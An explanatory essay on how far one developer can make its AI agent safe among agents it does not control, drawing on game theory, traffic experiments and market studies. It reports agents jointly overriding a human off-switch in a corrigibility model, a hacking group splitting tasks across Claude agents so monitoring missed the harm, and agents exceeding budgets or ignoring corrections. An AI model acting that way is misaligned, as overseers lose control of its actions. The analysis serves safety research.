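# Aligning one AI agent among agents its developer does not control

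## What one developer controls when other agents are involved

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. Companies use agents to answer customers, set prices and order supplies, and individuals use them to shop and book travel. Increasingly, these agents deal with agents that other companies built for other clients. A developer can train, instruct, restrict and test its own agent, but not the others. Researchers in AI safety, game theory and the study of markets all study how much safety a developer can secure under those conditions, both for its own client and for everyone else the agents affect.

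In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a buyer's agent haggled with a seller's agent over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's side chose its agent's model, goal (the lowest price), budget and some rules of conduct, such as keeping the budget secret unless necessary. Its agent could also walk away. The buyer's side did not choose the seller's model or goal, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. With GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, as seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. Those models are old and the sizes of these effects would differ today, but a buyer's developer still controls only the buyer's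 side.

Control is uneven even on the developer's own side. Some buyer agents in the experiment agreed to prices above the budget in their instructions; a cap in the payment software would have blocked the purchase whatever the model had agreed to. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found another weak lever. Agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals without asking anyone to sign off. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard got no significantly better prices, once Anthropic had allowed for their higher asking prices. The models on the two sides did matter. In parallel runs with mixed models, sellers' agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 got $24.18 on average from buyers' agents on the smaller Haiku 4.5, against $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. (Anthropic made every model in that market, so it is only a stand-in for a market of strangers.)

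An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An agent may have several principals, and their interests can conflict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties with a possible claim on one agent's behaviour. A *third-party agent* is one that someone other than the developer builds or runs, and the *counterparty* is the third-party agent that the developer's own agent is currently dealing with. *Local design* covers everything a developer can decide about its own agent: training, instructions, tools, limits and where to deploy it. *System-level safety* means that the interacting agents, taken together, cause no serious harm, including to people who take no part in the dealings.

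### Four aims

A developer that wants its agent to be "safe" among other agents may have any of four aims, and a design that serves one can undermine another.

Protecting the principal means guarding its money, its data and its interests in the deal. Avoiding harm to others means considering counterparties and outsiders too. These two goals conflict in price collusion. An agent that learns to follow a rival's price rises instead of undercutting them serves its principal very well, but consumers pay higher prices.

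Keeping the shared system stable is a separate problem, because a system can fail even when no single act wrongs anyone. For example, if most households used agents to shop for electricity, a small price cut by one supplier could make a mass of agents switch to it. The supplier would raise its price to cope with the surge, the agents would leave together for the next cheapest supplier, and the cycle would repeat, even though each agent was shopping sensibly.

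The remaining aim is to keep people able to intervene. Researchers use *corrigibility* to mean an agent's readiness to let authorised humans correct it, modify it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* separates this from submissiveness, which is following any instruction from anyone. The distinction matters among strangers because a counterparty could switch off or redirect a submissive agent at will. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), suspects that pressure to resist exploitation may tie agents more tightly to their current goals and so make them harder to correct. This is a plausible conjecture, so a developer cannot assume that an agent that learns to resist counterparties will defer to its overseers as readily as before.

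### Three tiers of deployment

How far a developer can pursue any of these aims depends on what rules bind the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, which they may have negotiated among themselves or taken from a marketplace operator. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure and no authority governs them all.

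Suppose a purchasing agent orders 1,000 units when its principal wanted 100. If the order goes to the same company's warehouse agent, the company controls both agents. It can require orders to use fixed fields instead of free text, so that an automatic check catches an unusual quantity. It can also read both agents' logs and restore both to a saved state.

If the warehouse instead belongs to another firm on the same trading platform, only the platform can require both sides to use the fields, and the two firms may still interpret a word like "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Each firm's log covers only its own systems. The goods may already be on a lorry, and cancelling the order depends on a contract clause or a dispute procedure, both of which work at human speed.

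On the open web, the company may have no contract clause to invoke and may never learn whose agent took the order. It can then rely only on the safeguards it built into its own agent beforehand, such as a spending cap, a short list of tools, human approval for large orders, and a refusal to deal with counterparties it cannot verify. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty in this tier as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. They also describe a more open approach, in which agents adopt voluntary standards and look for others that do the same, but this depends on identity registries and reputation systems that are still largely immature.

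An organisation can change tiers without deciding to. A help desk built for human customers, for example, leaves the first tier as soon as a customer sends an agent to it. The study describes entering a tier as a choice about where to deploy, but one of its warnings shows that this is not always so.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Rules and contracts matter so much because good conduct may not benefit an agent's side. Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different principals and agree to exchange data files. They send their files at the same moment, and each can send what it promised (cooperate) or worthless filler (defect). Game theory's standard approach is to give each agent a *payoff*, a number for how good the outcome is for its side. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff.

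| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The game is also the smallest example of a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if they all do so.

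A developer chooses one row of this table by designing its own agent. If it trains the agent always to cooperate, the agent's principal will get 3 or 0, and a selfish counterparty can choose between getting 3 and getting 5.

Agents can sustain cooperation in a *repeated game*, where the same agents play again and can respond to what happened before. Let *p* be the probability of a further round after each one, and suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in expectation. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more, but it isn't guaranteed, because permanent defection on both sides remains an equilibrium. The threat of defection also works only if each agent can recognise the other next time. In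 an open environment, an agent that defects can come back under a new name, which turns the repeated game into a series of one-off games.

"Cooperation" here means only that the two players benefit each other. If A and B are rival sellers who cooperate by keeping prices high, they each get their 3 at the buyers' expense, and the table doesn't include the buyers.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

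With more players, the dilemma becomes a problem of shared resources. Reid and colleagues describe agents that draw on one pool of credits for an online service, refilled daily. If ten agents share 1,000 calls a day and each makes 100 at a steady rate, the pool lasts until the refill. But extra calls help each agent a little with its own task, so every agent works at double that rate, and at midday the pool is empty and all ten stall. No agent has broken a rule or attacked another. If one developer holds its own agent to the rate of 100 a day, the pool lasts until about 12:38, by which time that agent has made 53 calls and each of the others 105.

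A company that owns all the agents can set quotas for them. If the agents belong to different companies, one that holds back loses out and the shared resource still fails, so Reid and colleagues see shared rules as the remedy. They cite simulations called GovSim, in which language models managing a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment usually exhausted the resource under neutral instructions, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

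Safety does not *compose*, meaning that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every agent in it has. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) starts from this premise in its summary of a Gradient Institute study. One reason is that a test of a single agent keeps its surroundings fixed, while in use each agent's behaviour changes the conditions the others face. Another is that harm can come from a combination of actions. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude break the work into tasks that looked harmless and hand them to other Claude agents. Anderson notes that monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the tasks.

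The quality of individual agents matters because many group failures start with one agent's error. In a public experiment that the Department describes, one agent invented a contact list, a second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the others tried to "recover" the lost data despite repeated human corrections. A more reliable first agent would have prevented this. Cases in which every agent passes its own test are harder.

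Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that corrigibility can fail in this way. Each agent in their model can act at once, wait for a human overseer's decision, or switch itself off. Its belief about how much good its action would do is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The overseer knows the true value but sometimes chooses wrongly, more often as *β* rises. An agent is individually corrigible if, with all the others off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. This holds exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*, so the agent defers as long as it is uncertain enough relative to the overseer's unreliability. A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium where no agent randomises, each agent does at least as well by waiting.

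Their example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, under a single marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times that of the second. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. The limit for deferring is then 0.5, so each agent on its own would wait. Together they face these expected payoffs, each by its own beliefs:

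| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If neither agent randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to act and override the manager's switch. Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

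The conditions are narrow: there is one overseer, everyone receives the same actual payoff, and the agents move simultaneously, cannot communicate, and hold fixed beliefs that are common knowledge. If the value of joint action is also exactly the sum of the separate values, individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group, whatever their number. But a small departure from that sum breaks this. If there is a bonus of 0.15 when both agents act, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action weighs 0.55 when it believes the other will act, which is over the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for several other ways of combining the values. They expect settings with several principals to be harder still, but have not analysed them.

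An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues informally illustrates a situation closer to that of separate developers. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act or wait for human approval. If both wait, each side gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and which one the systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

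These agents defer only when deferring gives them a higher payoff, but a developer can make its own agent defer regardless by withholding the means to act without approval. The agent then stays correctable whatever the other agent does, though if the other acts, the developer's side gets 2 instead of 3. If the other side can verify the restriction, its best reply is to wait as well, because it gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the counterparty would respond to an equally visible commitment to cooperate by defecting, which gives it 5.

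## How far one agent's conduct can change the whole system

The payoff tables so far had two players, so each agent was half of the system. A developer's agent usually meets many more, and what it can change depends partly on its *share*, meaning the fraction of the system's agents or of their activity that its developer's design governs. Activity is often the better measure, because one agent that places a third of all orders on a market affects prices more than fifty agents that each place one order a week. The effect also depends on how the agents influence one another, so good conduct by a tenth of them can bring about all of a possible improvement, a tenth of it, or none.

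### Contributing alone

The *public goods game* extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Suppose ten players each have one unit of money, which they can keep or pay into a pool. The pool triples, and all ten players share it equally, including any who paid nothing. If everyone pays, each player gets 3 units back and the group gains 20, compared with no gain if nobody pays.

If only one player contributes, the pool grows to 3 and returns 0.3 to each player. The contributor pays 1 and gets back 0.3, so it loses 0.7, while the other nine gain 2.7 between them. The group is better off by 2, a tenth of the possible 20. Each further contributor adds another 2 and gives up 0.7 compared with keeping its money, whatever the others do. In this game, the contributors' effect on the group's total gain is exactly proportional to their share of the players, and the principal of a well-behaved agent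 pays the cost of its contribution.

An owner with several agents in the game has more reason to contribute. If three of them contribute and no one else does, each loses 0.1. If four do, each gains 0.2. An owner with more than a third of the players can therefore contribute at a profit even if no one else contributes. This works only if the four agents share a principal. If they serve four different clients, each client would still gain 0.7 by having its own agent stop.

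In other problems, one good agent makes a far bigger difference. In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) consider both the public goods game and the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one player must bear a cost for everyone to benefit. Suppose ten agents depend on a failing online service, and one report to its operator will get it repaired. Reporting costs 1, and the repair is worth 3 to each agent. One agent that always reports raises the group's total payoff from 0 to 29, the maximum, and a second report would only add cost. A developer that controls a tiny share of the agents can therefore do a great deal of good in such cases, so it is worth finding out which tasks in a system need only one agent.

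### Routing part of the traffic

These calculations hold the other players' conduct fixed. In many systems the others adapt, and their response can cancel an improvement. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden studied this in traffic networks under the name *Stackelberg routing*, after an economic model in which a leader moves first and the rest respond. In his model, a planner directs a fixed share of the cars, and the other drivers then take whichever road is quickest for them.

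In a simple example, two roads connect two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road's travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of all cars using it, so it takes 18 minutes if 30% of the cars are on it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all choose it, and everyone's trip takes an hour. If the cars split evenly, half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

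Suppose one company's navigation agents steer 10% of the cars, and the company sends them all down the wide road. The other 90% stay on the narrow road, which now takes 0.9 hours. The average trip takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 hours, so rerouting a tenth of the traffic achieves more than a third of the possible improvement. With 50% of the cars, the company can cut the average to 0.75 hours.

The company's own customers need an hour for the trip, while everyone else needs 54 minutes in the first case and 30 in the second. Its customers are no worse off than when all drivers were selfish, but any one of them could save time by switching to a rival's app, so a company that routes cars this way may lose market share.

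The benefit disappears if the wide road in the example takes 0.8 hours instead of 1. When all drivers are selfish, 80% of the cars take the narrow road and 20% take the wide one, because both roads then take 0.8 hours. If the company moved its 10% from the narrow road to the wide one and nobody else reacted, 70% of the cars would remain on the narrow road and the average time would fall to 0.73 hours. But the narrow road would then be quicker, so selfish drivers would switch to it from the wide road until both took 0.8 hours again, returning the average to 0.8 hours.

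The company's restraint lowers the average only when its share passes 20%, because then no selfish drivers remain on the wide road to take the space it frees on the narrow one. At 30% the average falls to 0.73, and reaching the optimum of 0.64 requires control of 60% of the cars. Below the threshold, only a change to the drivers' incentives, such as a toll on the narrow road, would help. A developer that estimated its influence by assuming everyone else's behavior stayed fixed would have predicted an improvement at 10%, where there is none.

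Roughgarden proved limits on how bad the outcome can be when the planner works out the ideal division of all traffic, then fills the slowest roads in that plan with controlled cars first. Let *α* be the controlled share. On any number of parallel roads, the average delay is at most 1/*α* times the optimum. If each road's delay rises in a straight line with its traffic, the limit falls to 4/(3 + *α*) times the optimum, which is 1.33 with no control, 1.29 with 10% and 1.14 with half. The second example meets this limit at a share of 20%, where the delay of 0.8 is still 1.25 times the optimum. Finding the best plan for the controlled cars is harder. Roughgarden showed that it is NP-hard even on parallel roads with straight-line delays, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

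These guarantees depend on the roads being parallel. In networks of arbitrary shape, controlling less than all of the cars doesn't guarantee delays within a fixed multiple of the optimum. For any such share, there are networks where every plan for the controlled cars leaves delays far above the optimum, and the gap grows with the size of the network. The web of services that AI agents use is unlikely to resemble a few parallel roads, so a developer can't use these formulas to calculate its influence from its share and would have to simulate how others respond.

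### Fixing another player's score

An agent that deals repeatedly with one counterparty has more control than one might expect from the routing results. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced *zero-determinant strategies*, which let one player force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. One kind fixes the other player's average payoff.

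Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let the same two agents play it indefinitely. Agent A looks only at the last round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability that A cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3/4 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 1/4 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 1/2 |
| Both defected | 1/4 |

B now averages 2 per round. If B always defects, for example, A cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, so B gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.

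If B always cooperates instead, A cooperates with probability ¾ after a round in which it cooperated and ½ after a round in which it defected. Let *q* be the long-run fraction of rounds in which A cooperates. Then *q* = ¾*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 2/3. B gets 3 in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so its average is again 2.

The result holds for every strategy B could choose, however long its memory. Let *p*₁ be A's probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation and *p*₄ its probability after mutual defection. Once A has set its other two probabilities to match, B's average is

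[(1 − *p*₁) × 1 + *p*₄ × 3] / [(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₄].

This is a weighted average of 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the example the weights are equal, at 1/4 each, so the average is 2. By choosing other weights, A can hold B's payoff at any level from 1 to 3.

A can't fix its own payoff or the total. If B always defects, A averages 0.75 and the two together get 2.75. If B always cooperates, A averages 3.67 and together they get 5.67. B decides which of these happens. A's complete control over B's score gives it no influence over that decision, because B gets 2 either way and so has no reason to prefer the better outcome.

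Other zero-determinant strategies do give B a reason to cooperate, by making its payoff rise and fall with A's. In one that Press and Dyson call extortionate, A's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times B's. B does best by cooperating every round, which earns it about 1.91 and A about 3.73. In simulations, opponents that improved their own score in small steps ended up cooperating fully with extortionate strategies. An opponent that recognises the scheme can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both payoffs, in the hope of getting better terms.

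*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs using such strategies. The programs enforced the intended relation between the scores here too, and more than half of the extortionate ones eventually averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Control of this kind weakens quickly as the group grows. Hilbe and colleagues extended the theory to games with any number of players. In a repeated public goods game whose pool multiplies contributions by *r*, a single player can fix the others' average payoff only if the group has at most 2*r*/(*r* − 1) members. If the pool triples contributions, the limit is three members. In the ten-player game above, five agents would need to form an alliance with a joint strategy, according to their formula, and in very large groups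 the required share approaches half. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also concludes that more players, or a larger multiplier, reduce what one player can impose.

A lone agent still has one useful strategy in a group of any size, which is to cooperate with a probability equal to the fraction of the other players who cooperated in the last round. Hilbe and colleagues show that its long-run payoff then equals the average payoff of the others. This keeps its principal from falling behind but doesn't improve the group's outcome. If the other nine players never contribute, the agent soon stops contributing too.

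### One automated car among twenty

The best physical evidence that a small share of agents can sometimes change a whole system comes from road traffic. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows into a wave of stopped cars that travels backwards along the road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) produced such waves by having 21 or 22 cars drive round a single-lane circle 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead, close any gap and not overtake. Waves appeared within three minutes in each of three runs.

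One car then began to hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic, slowing further only when safety required it. Before a wave arrived, this car was driving more slowly than the cars ahead of it, which opened a gap. The gap closed as the wave came through, so the controlled car and the car behind it hardly had to brake.

| Run | How the one car was driven | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
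|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | By a program, with a target speed from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B | By a trained human, with a target speed from outside | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C | By a program using only the car's own measurements | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The changes compare the period when the wave first built up with the best period under control, so they somewhat overstate the method's effect. But run A also provides convincing evidence that the method worked. At a target of 7.5 metres per second, the wave almost vanished. When the researchers raised the target to 8, slightly faster than the traffic could flow, the wave came back, and when they returned to 7.5, it subsided. It reappeared after the human driver took over. The right speed depended on the traffic as a whole, and the program in run C, which had to estimate that speed from inside one car, slowed the traffic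 a little.

Controlling less than 5% of the cars was enough partly because drivers in a single lane can't pass the car in front, so those behind the controlled car drove more smoothly without having to agree to anything. On a ring, every wave also has to pass the controlled car repeatedly. Most importantly, nobody benefits from a traffic wave, and drivers behind the smooth car save fuel. In the routing example, by contrast, drivers cancelled the company's restraint because they gained by taking the space it left.

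On a real motorway, drivers can change lanes and a wave meets each car only once. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that an automated car regulates the traffic behind it, but its methods are for a single lane, and it leaves lane changes and overtaking for further work. A test on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022 put 100 automated cars into ordinary traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024), which describes the controllers that learned by trial and error, calls the test the largest of traffic-smoothing vehicles in the field up to 2023.

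In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of one of these cars, which ran a hand-designed controller in one of four lanes during the morning rush hour. The variance of speeds over the 1.4 kilometres behind it was half that among the cars ahead. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and waves reappeared at around 600 metres.

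The "spread" in the table above is the standard deviation, and variance is its square. The ring experiments cut variance by 75% to 96%, so the motorway effect was clearly weaker. The motorway estimate also comes from comparing the traffic ahead of and behind a single car on one morning, and other differences between those two stretches may account for part of the effect. Still, the motorway result makes it hard to dismiss the ring results as an artefact of a closed track. One car can smooth the traffic near it, but smoothing a whole road would take such cars at regular intervals.

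### Committed minorities

Language-model agents influence one another through what they write, which other agents are free to ignore. An agent has a reason to follow others when it gains by matching them, for example by using the same file format or the same word for a finished task. Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that groups of language-model agents settle on shared conventions that were not in any agent's instructions. They also found that a *committed minority*, a group of agents that stick to a different convention whatever the others do, can overturn an established convention if it is large enough.

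The size a committed minority needs to change a convention depends on the payoffs and on how agents judge what others do. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and each gets 1 if both use the same convention and 0 otherwise. An ordinary agent does better to switch once more than half of those it meets use the new convention. If matching on the new convention gives each agent 3 instead, an ordinary agent does better to switch once the minority exceeds a quarter, the point at which the expected payoffs are equal (3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾). Agents that judge by their last few meetings may switch earlier, because they can mistake a chance run of encounters with the minority for a trend. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, no committed minority is large enough to make cooperating the better choice, because defecting gives an agent more however many others cooperate.

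Minorities have had mixed success in changing how a group treats its members. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, in a residential facility where an authority figure put them under increasingly coercive pressure. In one experiment, run in Japanese, two of the ten were also told to address individuals by name when protecting them, instead of appealing to the group. The habit didn't spread. These groups used about 113 group words, such as "everyone" and "together", for each reference to an individual, compared with about 114 in the comparison groups.

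This is weaker evidence against minority influence than it looks. In the test groups but not the comparison groups, the other eight agents had standard instructions to protect the vulnerable and refuse coercion. Giving those instructions to all ten agents in an earlier experiment had raised the ratio of group words from about 27 to 181, so the instructions may have masked some spread of the new habit. The two agents also set a poor example, since about 83% of their own protective remarks were still appeals to group harmony.

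In Fukui's English-language groups of ten, giving two agents protective instructions improved the group's average score, but it may have changed little beyond what those two agents said. The score rises with sexual content and retreat into inner monologue and falls with protective speech. It averaged 1.27 with no specially instructed agents, 0.32 with two agents following the standard protective instructions, and −1.22 with all ten following them. Instructing a fifth of the agents thus produced 38% of the full improvement. However, the score includes the two agents' own contributions, and a statistical test found no significant departure from a straight-line relationship between the score and the number of instructed agents.

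The same instructions had the opposite effect in Japanese, where the index rose from −0.52 with no instructed agents to −0.34 with two and 1.00 with all ten. When Fukui repeated the comparison with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. So a developer can't assume that a minority of agents that improves the group in one test will do so elsewhere. To measure its own agent's influence, the developer would have to run the group with and without that agent's good conduct, in the language the agents will use, and score only the other agents.

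### A popular model as a bloc

Many companies build their agents on the same few language models, so one provider's model can run a large share of the agents in a system even when each of its customers has only a small share. Training the model changes all those agents at once, so the provider can produce joint strategies that separate players would have to negotiate. If one model runs five of the ten players in the public goods game and its provider trains it to contribute, the group secures half of the possible gain.

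But copies of one model also tend to make the same choice when they should make different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time and worked on a computer game in a shared code repository. Each could create a *branch*, a separate line of work, and choose its name. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 therefore had at least a 35% chance of choosing the same name, although the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

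The agents also made similar choices in larger decisions. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents that act alike can also overload a shared queue. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because their instructions and histories differ and they won't all run on its model Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

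The two-road example shows how this can waste control of a large share of the cars. Suppose the wide road again takes one hour, and a popular model steers 90% of the cars. Every copy reasons that the wide road is the considerate choice and takes it. The average delay is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 hours, the same as a company achieved with only 10% of the cars. If the model steers every car, the average goes back to a full hour, the same as when all drivers were selfish.

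Local design can fix this particular problem by making the copies act differently. With 90% of the traffic, each copy should take the wide road with a probability of 5/9, which puts half of all cars on it and lowers the average to about 0.75. Similarly, a random suffix would make the branch names differ. Ordinary software should generate the random number, since copies that each pick their own may pick the same one. In the routing case, the provider also has to know its share of the traffic, because the right probability depends on it. A model with half the traffic, for example, should send every car down the wide road.

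A company that builds on a popular model can change its own agent's instructions, but not how the provider's other customers use the model. Its influence is therefore only as large as its own agents' share of the system. Its exposure is much larger, because its agent may make the same mistake as thousands of others at the same moment. The company should estimate its influence by counting the agents whose design it controls, and its risk by counting every agent that runs on the same model.

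## What only the rules of the system can fix

In the two-road example where the wide road takes 0.8 hours, a company that steered a tenth of the cars couldn't shorten the average trip, but the operator of the narrow road can do so by charging a toll. If drivers dislike the toll as much as 0.4 hours of travel, they will use the narrow road only until it takes 0.4 hours, because the toll and the trip together are then as bad as 0.8 hours on the wide road. That puts 40% of the cars on the narrow road and reduces the average trip to 0.64 hours, the optimum. The toll offsets the time saved, so no driver is better off at first, but the operator can return the revenue to all drivers.

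*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to set a system's rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Whoever sets the rules can make participants pay, check who they are, punish them and shut them out. A developer that only sends an agent into the system can do very little of this.

### Payments, identity, punishment and exclusion

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose charging agents a fee to add entries to a shared database. Near-duplicate entries make everyone's searches less accurate but cost the agent that adds them almost nothing. The database could compare each new entry with its existing ones, then charge a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information. A single developer could stop its own agent from adding duplicates, but not the other agents.

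Fines can resolve a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. If a marketplace fines every defector more than 2, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. If it catches only one defection in four, the fine has to exceed 8. The marketplace can require a deposit to make sure it collects the fine, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for high-consequence tasks.

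Fines and bans do little to deter an agent that can return under a new name. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind them. A marketplace can refuse entry to any agent without a verified legal owner, so that penalties fall on the owner.

Agents can sometimes exclude defectors without a central judge. In public goods games that Fu and colleagues ran with language-model agents in 2025, the cooperation rate rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut their links to defectors, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). The system still had to track reputations and let agents choose whom to deal with.

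### One buyer and one seller

Sometimes no set of rules can make every worthwhile deal happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) for the smallest possible market, with one seller, one buyer and one object.

Suppose the object is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer. Each side knows its own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A deal is worth making whenever *b* is greater than *s*, and creates a gain of *b* − *s* for the two to divide. If every such deal went through, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a deal as zero.

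A buyer does better by pretending to value the object less, and a seller by pretending to value it more. A market could remove this incentive by charging the buyer *s* and paying the seller *b*, so that neither side's own report affects its price. Both would then report honestly, and each would receive the whole gain from the trade. But the market would lose *b* − *s* on every deal, for an average loss of 1/6, so it would need a subsidy as large as the whole gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can bring about every worthwhile deal with a smaller subsidy, as long as either side may refuse to take part.

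The proof covers every form of bargaining, including long negotiations in free text, because a trusted program could ask both sides for their values and then bargain for each exactly as that side would have done. If a side could gain by lying to the program, its original bargaining strategy wouldn't have been its best one. Every equilibrium of a bargaining procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both sides report their values honestly, so it is enough to study honest reports.

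Without a subsidy, the best possible rules allow a deal only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. A gap of size *d* between the values has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64.

This is about 84% of the full 1/6. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller who values the item at *s* asks for ⅔*s* + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.5 therefore asks for 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.60.

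A developer could instead have the buyer's agent offer its full value of 0.70. It would then close this deal at 0.64. But averaged over all the sellers it might meet, its principal's gain would fall from 0.101 to 0.076, because it would pay more in the deals it was going to get anyway. The sellers' average gain would rise from 0.113 to 0.169, and the joint gain would come very close to the maximum. So one frank agent in someone else's market can repair much of the inefficiency, at its principal's expense. (An agent that offers 0.55 isn't lying, so a rule against lying wouldn't change these results.)

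The owner of the market may not want the best rules for the traders either. If the two can trade only through a broker that sets the rules for its own profit, the broker will block every deal with a gap below 1/2.

| Rules | Smallest gap that leads to a deal | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal, with a subsidy of 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rules without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
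| Most profitable rules for a broker | 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The broker also keeps half the gain in the last row, which leaves the traders with a quarter of what they could have gained from trade. A developer comparing marketplaces should therefore look at who profits from the rules as well as how strict they are.

The theorem assumes that the two values are private and independent, that their ranges overlap, and that every value in them is possible. It also assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, that either can refuse to trade, and that nobody subsidises them. Dropping an assumption can make fully efficient trade possible, and this gives some guidance on where to send an agent.

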